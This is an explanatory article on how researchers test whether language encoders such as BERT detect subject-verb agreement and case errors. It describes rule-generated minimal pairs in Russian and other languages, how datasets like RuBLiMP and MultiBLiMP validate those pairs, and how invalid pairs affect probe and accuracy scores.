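# Do language encoders notice agreement and case errors? Tests with minimally corrupted sentences

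## Agreement, case and what an encoder can be asked

A language encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole sentence at once and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each piece of it. It learns whatever grammar it has by predicting words in very large amounts of text, not from rules that people write into it. Since about 2018, linguists and computer scientists have tried to find out how much grammar encoders learn this way. One method is to introduce one error into a correct sentence, by rule, and check whether the network treats the corrupted version differently. The change, called a perturbation, may break the agreement between a verb and its subject or put the subject in the wrong case.

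### Agreement and case

Subject-predicate agreement requires the predicate, usually a verb, to match its subject in number, person or gender. "It makes a huge difference" is correct, while "It make a huge difference" has an agreement error. The incorrect sentence comes from *Morph Call* (Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova, 2021), a suite of tests for encoders in four languages. The two sentences form a minimal pair, which is a correct and an incorrect sentence that differ in a single grammatical feature.

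Russian predicates match their subjects in more ways. In *Ya poedu v Moskvu* ("I will go to Moscow") the verb is in the first person, and the second-person form *poedesh'* would be an error. In the past tense the verb shows gender instead of person. *Dosug byl ves'ma odnoobrazen* ("The leisure was pretty monotonous") has a masculine subject, so the feminine *byla* would be wrong.

Agreement is a useful test because other words often separate the subject from its verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun other than the subject whose features differ from the subject's and may lead to the wrong verb form.

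Case is the form of a noun or pronoun that marks its role in the sentence. English keeps it mainly in pronouns ("I see them", "they see me"). Russian has six productive cases (Iggesen, *Number of Cases*, in the World Atlas of Language Structures). For example, *karta* ("map") is the nominative, the usual case of a subject, and *kartu* is the accusative, the usual case of a direct object. Mikhailov and colleagues take the question *Kak vy vidite situatsiyu v Rossii?* ("How do you find the situation in Russia?") and replace the nominative *vy* with the accusative *vas*. The result is about as bad as "How does him find the situation?" in English.

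A word can keep the same form when its case changes. In another chapter of the atlas, *Case Syncretism*, Baerman and Brown define syncretism as a single inflected form corresponding to two or more case functions. The Russian noun *zavod* ("factory") has the same form in the nominative and the accusative, so a program that corrupts a sentence by switching the noun between these cases returns the original sentence. English "you" also has the same form as subject and object, so the translation of the *vy* example cannot show the error.

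English offers little material for these tests. A regular present-tense verb changes only in the third person singular, where it takes *-s*. The past tense shows agreement only in "was" and "were", and nouns do not change between subject and object. The counts in *Morph Call* reflect this. Its sentences come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with grammatical structure and word features. They yielded 11,622 Russian examples for errors in the number of the subject but only 589 English ones. Larger Russian treebanks explain part of that gap, though probably not most of it. The Russian set was nearly twenty times as large as the English set for subject number, but only about three times as large for a task that just required deleting common function words. German supplied 35,164 examples for errors in the number of the predicate, and English 1,397. The suite has 23,587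 examples for errors in the case of the subject, all of them Russian.

Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, describe how the case of a Georgian subject depends on the tense of the verb. The word for "child" is *bavshvi* (nominative) in "the child draws a picture" and *bavshvma* (ergative) in "the child drew a picture". A third class of verb forms, close to the English "has drawn", requires *bavshvs* (dative). Each such sentence therefore has one right form and two wrong ones, and identifying the right one requires looking at the verb.

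### What an encoder computes

Most of the classic results come from BERT, an encoder that Google researchers released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that the model first cuts a sentence into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps a common word such as "have" whole and splits rarer words into several pieces. While assembling test sentences for *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) found that "admires", for example, is not in the vocabulary as a single piece. Each piece starts with a vector that encodes its identity and position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer recomputes every piece's vector using information from all the other pieces. The last layer produces one vector per piece, with 768 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger,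 but researchers can also take the vectors from any earlier layer.

An encoder's vector for a word depends on the words around it. "Make" gets one vector in "They make a huge difference" and another in "It make a huge difference", and the vector for "difference" may also change slightly. The tests depend on this, because a fixed dictionary of word vectors would give "make" the same vector in both sentences.

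Many tests need one vector for the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues, who designed BERT, classify texts using the final vector of a special marker placed at the start of the input, but they warn that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until the model has been trained further on a specific task. A common alternative, which Mikhailov and colleagues adopt, is to average the vectors of all the pieces. If three pieces had the two-number vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), the sentence vector would be (1, 1). Averaging is crude because it discards the link between each vector and its word, and in a sentence of twenty pieces the wrong word's own vector contributes only a twentieth of the result.

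BERT learned by filling gaps in text. During training, a program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them behind a mask symbol, and adjusts the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Decoders such as the GPT models, the other main family, predict each word only from the words before it. Devlin and colleagues explain that a next-word predictor can't simply look in both directions, because over several layers each word would indirectly "see itself" and the prediction would become trivial. Masking avoids this by removing the word to be predicted from the input.

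The difference between decoders and masked language models matters a good deal for case errors. When a decoder has processed only *Kak vas*, there is no error yet, since *Kak vas zovut?* is the ordinary Russian for "What is your name?". The error appears only at *vidite*. In Georgian, as Gallagher and Heyer point out, the verb often comes at the end of the sentence, after the noun whose case it determines, so a decoder has to choose the noun's form without the verb. A masked language model can use the verb when it fills the gap, but the surrounding words may also give it clues that the experimenter doesn't want. In "The keys are tools", the plural "tools" reveals the number of the verb, and Goldberg dropped many sentences with "is" and "are" for this reason.

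### Three questions

The least demanding test of an encoder is whether a separate classifier can detect the error from its vectors. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects its vectors for correct and corrupted sentences, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations, and cautions that it has known limitations. If the probe succeeds, the vectors carry some signal that separates the two groups, but that signal may not be grammatical and the encoder may not use it. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that large probes may also "learn the task" on their own, so that a high score reflects the probe's training more than the encoder's.

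One can instead test without a classifier whether the model gives the correct form a higher probability. For example, one can hide the verb in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". If "are" is more probable across many such sentences, the model's predictions follow the agreement rule in those sentences. This doesn't show how the model arrives at them, because a preference for frequent forms or familiar word combinations can produce the same choice.

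Researchers can also change the information about number inside the network during the computation. If the preferred verb form then changes, that information influences the prediction. This result does not by itself rule out that the change damaged something else, or show that the model has no other route to the right answer. Such tests are useful because a model can hold information without using it. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) reviewed the early research in *A Primer in BERTology* and found evidence of syntactic structure in BERT's vectors, but also evidence that BERT was insensitive to malformed input. They reasoned that either BERT's knowledge of syntax was incomplete or BERT did not need that knowledge for its tasks, and they thought the latter more likely.

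### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a model or a probe gets right. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is one half with two candidate forms and one third with the three Georgian forms. Guessing can score higher if the data are uneven. For example, 68% of the subjects in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected were singular, so a program that always answered "singular" would have scored 0.68 without any knowledge of grammar.

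ROC-AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen erroneous sentence a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, and 0.5 is guessing whatever the mix of sentences. Suppose that a probe assigns these error scores to three minimal pairs:

| Pair | Corrupted sentence | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |

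If scores above 0.5 count as errors, the probe classifies four of the six sentences correctly, an accuracy of 0.67. ROC-AUC compares each corrupted sentence with each correct one, which makes nine comparisons. The corrupted sentence scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If each sentence is compared only with its own partner, the corrupted one scores higher every time, for an accuracy of 1.00.

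The same six numbers thus give three different scores. Comparison within pairs is the most lenient here because both sentences share all their other words, so whatever makes sentence A look odd in general cancels out. A ROC-AUC of 0.75 from a probe and an accuracy of 0.95 from a comparison of verb forms measure different things, so they do not show that the model does better in the comparison.

### From recurrent networks to BERT

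This line of work began in 2016, before BERT existed, when Linzen and colleagues studied the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. They built about 1.35 million problems from Wikipedia, each consisting of a sentence up to a present-tense verb, and trained the network on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The network erred in only 0.83% of the test cases, but most sentences are easy enough that a baseline given only the common nouns erred in just 4.2%.

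When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to around 6%, while the baseline's reached 46%. With four attractors, the network's error rate was 17.6% and the baseline's was 84%, far worse than chance. The network had evidently learned something about which noun was the subject, though it relied heavily on function words. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, its error rate was 9.9% if the clause began with "that" or a similar word and 25% if that word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

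Linzen and colleagues also varied the training. In one version, they flipped the number of the verb in half of the training sentences and trained the network to judge whole sentences as grammatical or not, without telling it where the error was. The error rate rose to 2.5%. In another, they trained an ordinary language model only to predict the next word, then tested which of the two verb forms it found more probable. It erred in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A much larger language model from Google still failed on 28.5% of a sample of sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement and that networks needed explicit instruction.

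That conclusion no longer held by 2018, when, as Goldberg notes, other researchers had trained recurrent language models that came close to the explicitly taught ones. Goldberg then gave BERT the 2016 sentences with the verb masked, expecting it to fail because its only built-in information about word order is a position label on each word piece. The smaller model chose the right form 97% of the time with either one attractor or four. The comparison with the LSTM is not strict, since BERT had more training text, saw the rest of the sentence after the verb, and was tested on a somewhat reduced set of items. Still, BERT was trained only to fill gaps in text, and it handled the cases that the language models of 2016 got wrong.

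Researchers still use the test. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies a version of it to the smaller BERT and traces how sentence structure develops across layers. One of its failures is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". This is surprising because both nouns are plural, so "architects" is not an attractor in the 2016 sense. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) extends the approach to decoders, using minimal pairs with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb to locate the parts of the Pythia models that handle agreement.

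## Generating errors by rule and checking that they are errors

Linzen and colleagues generated errors by swapping the singular and plural forms of English present-tense verbs. This rule is fairly reliable because most English verbs have only two present-tense forms. Russian needs more care because a verb or noun has many forms, other words in the sentence may depend on the one that changes, and a rule that looks sound can turn one correct sentence into another. If a tenth of the generated errors in a dataset are actually correct Russian, even a model with perfect grammar will appear to miss some errors.

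### One sentence, step by step

*RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) generates 45,000 Russian minimal pairs by rule, 1,000 for each of 45 kinds of error. Eleven kinds concern agreement between subject and predicate. The paper illustrates a wrong case after a preposition with the source sentence *Vpervye kosmonavt spal v nevesomosti* ("An astronaut slept in zero gravity for the first time"), which works just as well for agreement.

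A program can't corrupt the agreement until it knows which word is the subject. Mikhailov and colleagues started from treebanks, where this annotation already exists, and kept sentences of 5 to 25 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Taktasheva and colleagues started from plain text. They collected sentences of 6 to 50 tokens from Wikipedia, Wikinews and digitised books, then ran a parser, a program that assigns grammatical structure automatically. For the astronaut sentence the annotation amounts to this:

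| Word | Meaning | Form | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vpervye* | for the first time | adverb | modifies *spal* |
| *kosmonavt* | astronaut | noun, nominative, masculine singular | subject of *spal* |
| *spal* | slept | verb, past, masculine singular | predicate |
| *v* | in | preposition | goes with *nevesomosti* |
| *nevesomosti* | zero gravity | noun, prepositional case, feminine singular | modifies *spal* |

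The program now needs another form of the verb. For Russian, both teams use pymorphy2, a rule-based tool with a large dictionary that lists a word's possible grammatical analyses and can produce the form with given features. Replacing *spal* with its plural, *spali*, gives *Vpervye kosmonavt spali v nevesomosti*, which is about as bad as "an astronaut were asleep". Changing the subject instead to the plural *kosmonavty* also produces a number error, and changing it to the dative *kosmonavtu* produces a case error. Mikhailov and colleagues do the same for English with lemminflect, and for French and German with tables of word forms from Wiktionary.

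Looking up a word on its own is risky because many forms are ambiguous. UniMorph, a database of word forms in 183 languages, has four entries for the English "saw": the past tense of "see", the noun, and two forms of the verb "to saw". A program that picked the wrong entry could turn "We saw a bird" into "We saws a bird", which changes the verb itself as well as its agreement. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore match each dictionary analysis with the parser's analysis of the whole sentence. They also keep only original sentences whose subject and predicate agree according to the dictionary. This should also remove some parsing mistakes, since a noun wrongly labelled as the subject will often disagree with the verb.

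A variant of the rule makes harder items. In *Mestnost' vokrug sela sil'no zabolochena* ("The area around the village is very marshy"), the subject *mestnost'* is feminine and *sela* ("village") is neuter, so "village" is an attractor. The program makes the predicate agree with the attractor, giving the neuter *zabolocheno*, instead of picking any wrong form.

### Filled templates and edited sentences

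The older alternative is to write a template, such as "The [noun] that the [noun] [verb] is [adjective]", and fill its slots from short word lists. CLAMS, a collection of agreement tests in five languages (Mueller et al., 2020), uses this method. Native speakers translated the English templates and vocabulary into the other languages. The Russian part has about 40,100 pairs.

Templates have real advantages. Their author knows the structure of every sentence in advance, so there is no parser to make mistakes. One can add an attractor or a relative clause at will and use the same words with and without it, so that a difference in scores probably comes from the structure. The price is variety, as figures from Taktasheva and colleagues show:

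| | Russian CLAMS | RuBLiMP, syntactic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40,100 | 28,000 |
| Different tokens | 126 | 57,900 |
| Different sentence patterns | 70 | 15,900 |
| Average uses of each pattern | 573 | 1.8 |
| Average sentence length in tokens | 7.6 | 11.1 |

Each template is used 573 times, so a mistake in one can spoil hundreds of pairs. If a model handles one verb unusually, the effect also recurs throughout the data. The 40,100 pairs therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would. Mistakes in edited corpus sentences are more scattered, though a faulty rule can still produce many of them.

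RuBLiMP also audits the Russian part of CLAMS. Three of its authors read 50 random pairs and judged about 60% to be plausible minimal pairs. About 20% were odd or impossible to interpret, such as "The doctors that the leaders want are big". Another 15% did not isolate the agreement error. In *Klienty govoryat i zhdali* ("The clients are speaking and were waiting"), for example, the supposedly correct sentence already mixes tenses, so the corrupted version, with the singular *zhdal*, contains more than one error. The remaining 5% were repetitive, like "The senator likes to watch TV and likes to watch TV", or broke off abruptly. Taktasheva and colleagues blame the translated vocabulary and the lack of control over ambiguity.

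The audit was small: each author read only about 17 pairs, apparently without a second reader, and all three had just built a competing dataset. The percentages must be approximate, since 15% of 50 is not a whole number. Strange sentences are also a less serious fault than the 15% of pairs that don't isolate the error. "The doctors that the leaders wants are big" is odd, but its agreement error is clear, and some researchers use nonsense on purpose to keep meaning out of the test. Even so, the audit is a good reason to read the sentences before trusting a score on them, particularly as one multilingual model's scores on the two datasets' agreement tests differed by 37 points.

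Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, combined templates with editing. They built 96 artificial languages, each with a complete formal grammar. They had GPT-4o write English sentences to fit their templates, translated these into the artificial languages by program, and then corrupted them by rule. In one language, "He likes readingca bookob" is correct and "He likes readsca bookob" is not. Because they had the full grammar, they could check whether each corrupted sentence was really ungrammatical, and some turned out to have a legitimate analysis. Nobody can run such a check on Russian, because no formal grammar covers everything that Russian speakers accept.

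Other datasets use errors from learners' writing or pairs that linguists wrote by hand. Handwritten pairs may fail to isolate grammar too. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of multilingual training, found only one grammar test for Indonesian, LINDSEA, in which choosing the right sentence sometimes depends on whether its meaning is plausible.

### How a rule can fail to make an error

Sometimes the new form is identical to the old one, as with the nominative and accusative of *zavod*, but comparing the two strings easily catches this. A second reading of a new form is harder to notice. Taktasheva and colleagues accept a changed noun only if no other form in its declension looks the same. *Kosmonavty* passes because it can only be the nominative plural, while *kosmonavta* fails because it is both genitive and accusative. The filter leaves out many ordinary forms, so the resulting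 scores measure how models handle unambiguous ones.

A related failure occurs when a word does not show the feature, as with number in the English "walked" or person in the Russian *spal*. RuBLiMP's program checks that the subject and the predicate can inflect for features such as number, gender or person before it changes either.

A more troublesome case is a new form that differs from the old one but is also correct, as can happen with words for occupations. *Vrach prishel* ("The doctor came") has a masculine verb, but *Vrach prishla* is normal when the doctor is a woman. *Kosmonavt* belongs to the same group, so the feminine *spala* would not reliably produce an error in the astronaut sentence, although the plural *spali* does. Taktasheva and colleagues do not change a predicate's gender if the subject is a proper name or is on their list of job words, taken from the Russian National Corpus.

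Negation can also make an intended error grammatical. The subject of a negated Russian sentence is sometimes in the genitive, and the verb then defaults to the third person singular neuter. *Pis'mo ne prishlo* ("The letter did not come") has a nominative subject. If a program changes the subject to the genitive to make a case error, it produces *Pis'ma ne prishlo* ("No letter came"), which is correct Russian. Taktasheva and colleagues class agreement errors with genitive subjects separately and change only the verb. In *Predposylok dlya muzykal'noy kar'ery v ee sem'ye ne bylo* ("There were no preconditions for a musical career in her family"), they replace the neuter singular *bylo* with the plural *byli*.

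Changing a subject's case can also leave a sentence grammatical when there is no negation. *Oni zhdut* means "They are waiting". With the accusative pronoun it becomes *Ikh zhdut*, "People are waiting for them", because Russian uses a third-person plural verb without a subject for unspecified people. A rule that changes subjects from nominative to accusative needs to exclude such sentences, for example by requiring that the verb already has an object. The rule is safe for *Kak vy vidite situatsiyu v Rossii?*, the example Mikhailov and colleagues use, because *situatsiyu* ("the situation") is already the object.

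Finally, a rule can introduce more than one error into a sentence. In *Novaya mashina stoit vo dvore* ("A new car is standing in the yard"), the singular adjective *novaya* agrees with *mashina*. Changing the noun to the plural *mashiny* breaks its agreement with both the verb and the adjective. A model may then detect the corruption only from the mismatch between the adjective and the noun next to it, which doesn't require identifying the subject. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore never change a subject that controls the form of any word besides the predicate. In this sentence they would have to change the verb instead, to the plural *stoyat*.

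Their filter has a gap, which shows in the example they print for number agreement with a noun subject. The sentence describes Pua-Katiki as an extinct shield volcano on Easter Island. The predicate is the noun *vulkan* ("volcano"), which the program changes to the plural *vulkany* while leaving its two adjectives, *potukhshij* ("extinct") and *shchitovidnyj* ("shield-shaped"), singular. Pua-Katiki is a foreign name without a Russian number ending, so the most visible error is the mismatch between the adjectives and the noun rather than the one between subject and predicate. One example is little evidence of how common this is, but the rule protects the dependents of a changed subject and, as described, not those of a changed predicate.

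Much less is known about the filters in *Morph Call*. Mikhailov and colleagues write that language-specific rules control the quality of their errors, but they don't list the rules, and neither the paper nor its appendices report a check by human readers. They acknowledge that changing one aspect of a sentence can cause ambiguity elsewhere. The lack of a human check matters most for subject case, where the later human check of RuBLiMP can't stand in for one because none of that dataset's eleven kinds of subject-predicate error changes the subject's case.

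### What human readers found

Three native speakers with training in computational linguistics wrote the RuBLiMP rules from the literature on Russian grammar, and one of the paper's authors reviewed each set. Taktasheva and colleagues then recruited 20 linguistics students from Russian universities to check the generated sentence pairs. The students trained on ten explained examples and had to get more than 70% of them right. For each pair, they saw the correct sentence, the corrupted one and the name of the feature that was supposed to differ. They answered "yes" if the pair isolated that feature, "N/A" if the original sentence was ungrammatical, and "no" for other faults, including implausible pairs, pairs of two grammatical sentences and pairs with more than one change.

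One pair in five was a check whose answer the authors already knew, and the students got more than 75% of these right on average. The authors combined the votes with a standard method that gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. Individual votes agreed with the combined result 92.5% of the time. The reported total is 2,350 pairs, although 50 pairs for each of 45 kinds of error would make 2,250.

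The students accepted 94.35% of the pairs overall and 95.87% of those for subject-predicate agreement. The agreement figure hides some variation, as the percentages of valid pairs for each kind show:

| Subject | Number | Gender | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative noun phrase | 96.00 | 97.96 | 100.00 |
| Genitive, with a negated predicate | 85.71 | 91.84 | 89.36 |
| Whole clause | 97.83 | 100.00 | 97.96 |
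| Any subject, with an attractor | 100.00 | 97.96 | not tested |

Genitive subjects have the lowest share in every column, and number is the worst of all. The paper does not explain the failures, but syncretism is a likely cause. The genitive singular of many feminine nouns is the same as their nominative plural. In *Problemy ne vozniklo* ("No problem arose"), *problemy* is genitive singular. Changing the verb to the plural gives *Problemy ne voznikli* ("The problems did not arise"), which is grammatical. The filter for ambiguous nouns would miss this because it examines the word that changes, which here is the verb. Gender errors don't have this problem, because no reading of *problemy* fits a feminine singular verb. Syncretism can't be the only cause, however, because the genitive pairs for gender and person are also worse than average.

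These percentages are rough. The 85.71% is 42 valid pairs out of 49, and with so few pairs the true share could easily be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The students may also have been slightly too lenient, because they saw each sentence already marked as wrong, next to the name of the error, and that is easier to approve than an unlabelled sentence.

RuBLiMP also contains case errors in words other than subjects, which give some idea of how well rules for case can work. The students accepted every pair with a wrong case after a preposition, 87.5% of those where the wrong form replaced an accusative object, and only 78.05% of those with a wrong case after a noun derived from a verb. So how often a rule produces a real case error depends heavily on the construction, and we can't tell from these figures what share of the subject errors in *Morph Call* would be accepted.

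### Checking a rule across 101 languages

Expert rules and student readers are practical for one language. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) wanted agreement tests for as many languages as possible, so they replaced much of the expert judgement with treebank statistics. Their dataset has 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages and covers subject agreement with finite verbs and participles in number, person and gender.

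Their program first extracts sentences with a clearly annotated subject and verb. It drops subjects joined by "and" or similar words, because the parts may differ in number or gender, and it drops sentences with marked typos or foreign words. The researchers also excluded some treebanks entirely, including the German treebanks HDT, because of its annotation quality, and LIT, because its language is historical. Mikhailov and colleagues had used both, so their large German sample is less reassuring than its size suggests, although the errors they generated from it may still be valid.

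The next step tests whether the language requires the agreement. The program counts how often verbs match their subjects, separately for each value of the feature, each type of verb and each order of subject and verb. If agreement is obligatory, verbs should almost always match. In Dutch, 98.9% of plural subjects that precede the verb have a plural verb. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, because a plural subject can take a singular verb and usually does. Changing *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* ("The boys are walking") to *Oğlanlar yürüyor* therefore makes the sentence more typical rather than ungrammatical. Singular subjects in Turkish have singular verbs 97.5% of the time, so a Turkish test can use only errors that give a singular subject a plural verb.

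Jumelet and colleagues use a binomial test to check whether each match rate differs reliably from 90%. If the rate is reliably above 90%, they treat agreement as certain. If it is reliably below, they discard the condition. If there are too few sentences to tell, they keep the pairs and mark the agreement as uncertain. For number agreement with finite verbs, 90 languages supplied at least ten pairs, and 80 of them passed the test in at least one condition. Because small treebanks supply fewer sentences, the languages with the smallest treebanks are likely to have the least certain pairs. Outside checks are also hardest to find for these languages.

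To make the error, the program looks up other forms of the word in UniMorph and in a second list that the researchers compiled from the treebanks. The second list contains some annotation mistakes from the treebanks. For example, the verb "walk" should have only one third-person singular present form, so if both "walks" and "walk" are listed with those features, one is mislabeled. The program then discards the much rarer form. One sentence can yield several pairs, since "He is" can become both "He are" and "He am".

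This procedure produced 1.4 million pairs, most of them in a few well-documented languages and many of them easy. Jumelet and colleagues kept at most 100 pairs for each condition and favoured rare types of sentence when sampling. For example, if 5% of the candidates contain an attractor and each sentence's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the frequency of its type, a sentence with an attractor is 19 times as likely to be drawn as one without. The actual procedure balances several such properties at once, including the distance between subject and verb and the particular words used.

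The statistical check can show that a rule holds for a class of sentences, but not whether a particular sentence is an exception. In Russian, job nouns and genitive subjects produced such exceptions. Some rules also apply to only part of a class. French participles agree with the subject after the auxiliary *être* ("elles sont montées") but not after *avoir* ("elles ont monté"), and the program does not separate the two. Jumelet and colleagues made spot checks and corrected individual languages after feedback from experts, but a full manual evaluation in 101 languages would have cost too much. There is therefore no estimate of the share of valid pairs to compare with RuBLiMP's figure of about 95%.

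### What invalid pairs do to a score

The damage from invalid pairs is easy to estimate under a simple assumption. Suppose that a model chooses the correct sentence in a share *a* of the valid pairs, that a share *e* of all pairs is invalid, and that the model's choice in an invalid pair is a coin toss. Its observed accuracy is then

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e*/2.

For number agreement with genitive subjects, 14.3% of the pairs were invalid, so *e* is 0.143. A perfect model, with *a* = 1, would score 0.857 + 0.071, or about 93%. By the same formula, a model with an observed score of 90% would be right on almost 97% of the valid pairs. The invalid pairs also shrink differences between models, so a true gap of ten points would be measured as 8.6.

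The same formula applies to the ROC-AUC of a probe if a share *e* of the "corrupted" sentences is correct and the probe can't distinguish them from other correct sentences. With *e* = 0.1, a probe that would score 0.80 on clean data scores 0.77. It may score lower in practice because its training data also contains false labels.

A model may also do better or worse than chance on the invalid pairs. If *b* is the share of these pairs in which it picks the sentence labelled correct, the observed accuracy is (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*. In the unfiltered Turkish pairs, *b* would be well below one half, since a competent model should prefer the more common singular verb and would lose points for doing so. If the two sentences are identical, *b* is 0, because Jumelet and colleagues count an answer as right only if the sentence labelled correct gets a strictly higher probability. When the corrupted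 sentence has an additional error, *b* is close to 1 and the invalid pairs raise the score. With *e* at 0.143, a perfect model could score anywhere from 86% to 100%.

People's own scores show that the coin toss is a poor description of RuBLiMP. Taktasheva and colleagues had 144 native speakers choose the grammatical sentence from 50 pairs of each kind, this time without labels and in random order. They scored above 95% on every kind, including those with the most invalid pairs:

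| Kind of error | Valid pairs | Ceiling with coin tosses | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong case after a noun derived from a verb | 78.05% | 89.0% | 96.00% |
| Negative pronoun ("never") replaced by an indefinite one ("ever") | 80.00% | 90.0% | 100.00% |
| Person as direct object replaced by a thing | 82.00% | 91.0% | 100.00% |
| Number agreement with a genitive subject | 85.71% | 92.9% | 97.96% |

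Chance explains at most part of this. One pair changes the score by about two points, so the last row could be a lucky sample, but four such results are unlikely to all be luck. Like people, the largest Russian decoder in the study scored above the ceiling, reaching 97.9% on the genitive pairs.

The better explanation is that one sentence in an invalid pair may still be better than the other. The students rejected pairs that failed to isolate the intended feature, whereas the native speakers only had to choose the better sentence. That choice is easier than usual when the corrupted sentence has two errors. It is also easy when the corrupted sentence is grammatical but absurd, and the instructions told people to pick the more natural sentence when in doubt. High human accuracy therefore shows that readers can tell the two sentences apart, but not that they use the tested grammatical feature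 to do so.

High scores still put some limit on the share of invalid pairs. According to *Copy First, Translate Later*, small models trained on a single language average 95.8% on MultiBLiMP's European languages. If models chose at random in invalid pairs, even a perfect model could not reach that score if more than 8.4% of pairs were invalid on average. The limit disappears if models tend to prefer the original sentence in invalid pairs, and there is good reason to expect that they do, since a person wrote the original and a program made the alternative. For example, *Vrach prishel* and *Vrach prishla* are both correct, but the masculine version is probably more common in print, and a model that merely favours common wording will be marked right for choosing it.

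## Classifiers trained on whole-sentence vectors

The simplest probes for errors receive one vector per sentence. Mikhailov and colleagues trained such probes in *Morph Call* for English, French, German and Russian. Their suite has 46 tasks, many of which concern the features of single words. Eight kinds of task use corrupted sentences, and five of these break agreement or case:

| What is wrong | Languages | Example |
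|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | all four | "The girls has either pink or brown" |
| Case of the subject | Russian | *Kak vas vidite situatsiyu v Rossii?* |
| Number of the predicate | all four | "It make a huge difference" |
| Gender of the predicate | Russian | *Dosug byla ves'ma odnoobrazen* |
| Person of the predicate | Russian | *Ya poedesh' v Moskvu* |

In the other three, a program deletes articles, deletes common function words in general, or changes the number of a demonstrative, as in the German *diesen Technik* for *dieser Technik* ("this technique").

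### From a sentence to a score

The four encoders are all multilingual. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R was trained on filtered web pages in 100. DistilBERT and MiniLM are distilled models, which means they were trained to imitate a larger model, in this case mBERT. DistilBERT has 6 layers and the others have 12.

Mikhailov and colleagues average the vectors of each sentence's word pieces at every layer. They then train a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the averaged vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the sentence contains an error. They use about 80% of the sentences for training, another 10% to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and the rest as a test set to compute a ROC-AUC for each layer. The published score is the mean over all layers, so it understates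 how well the best layer does.

The surface baselines use the same kind of classifier with features that require no encoder: sentence length in characters, counts of short character strings, counts of word pieces, or the average of fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. The counts cover sequences of up to four characters or word pieces and give less weight to those that occur in many sentences.

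Fixed word vectors should fail at agreement for a mathematical reason. For example, "The girl sings" and "The girls sing" are correct, while "The girls sings" and "The girl sing" are incorrect. When fixed vectors are averaged, a sentence's error score is the sum of one number per word, divided by the sentence's length. "The girl sing" scores higher than "The girl sings" only if "sing" contributes more than "sings", but "The girls sings" scores higher than "The girls sing" only if the opposite is true. The same conflict arises between "girl" and "girls". Whatever the numbers are, the incorrect sentences score higher in two of their four comparisons with correct ones (counting a tie as half), so the ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5.

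An encoder can exceed this limit because its vector for "sing" may depend on whether the subject is "girl" or "girls". In perfectly balanced data, a score above 0.5 would show that the encoder had combined information from the two words. Real data are not balanced like this. If most of the original subjects are singular, most of the corrupted ones are plural, and a classifier can beat 0.5 by treating plural nouns as a sign of corruption. The baselines show roughly how high a classifier can score with such shortcuts.

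### Scores for agreement and case

The table gives the scores of the encoders before any further training, next to the highest of the five baselines:

| Error | DistilBERT | MiniLM | mBERT | XLM-R | Best baseline | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian subject case | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 2,346 |
| Russian subject number | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1,165 |
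| Russian predicate number | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 897 |
| Russian predicate gender | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 553 |
| Russian predicate person | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 646 |
| German subject number | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1,009 |
| German predicate number | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 4,375 |
| French subject number | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 153 |
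| French predicate number | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 356 |
| English subject number | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 60 |
| English predicate number | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 142 |

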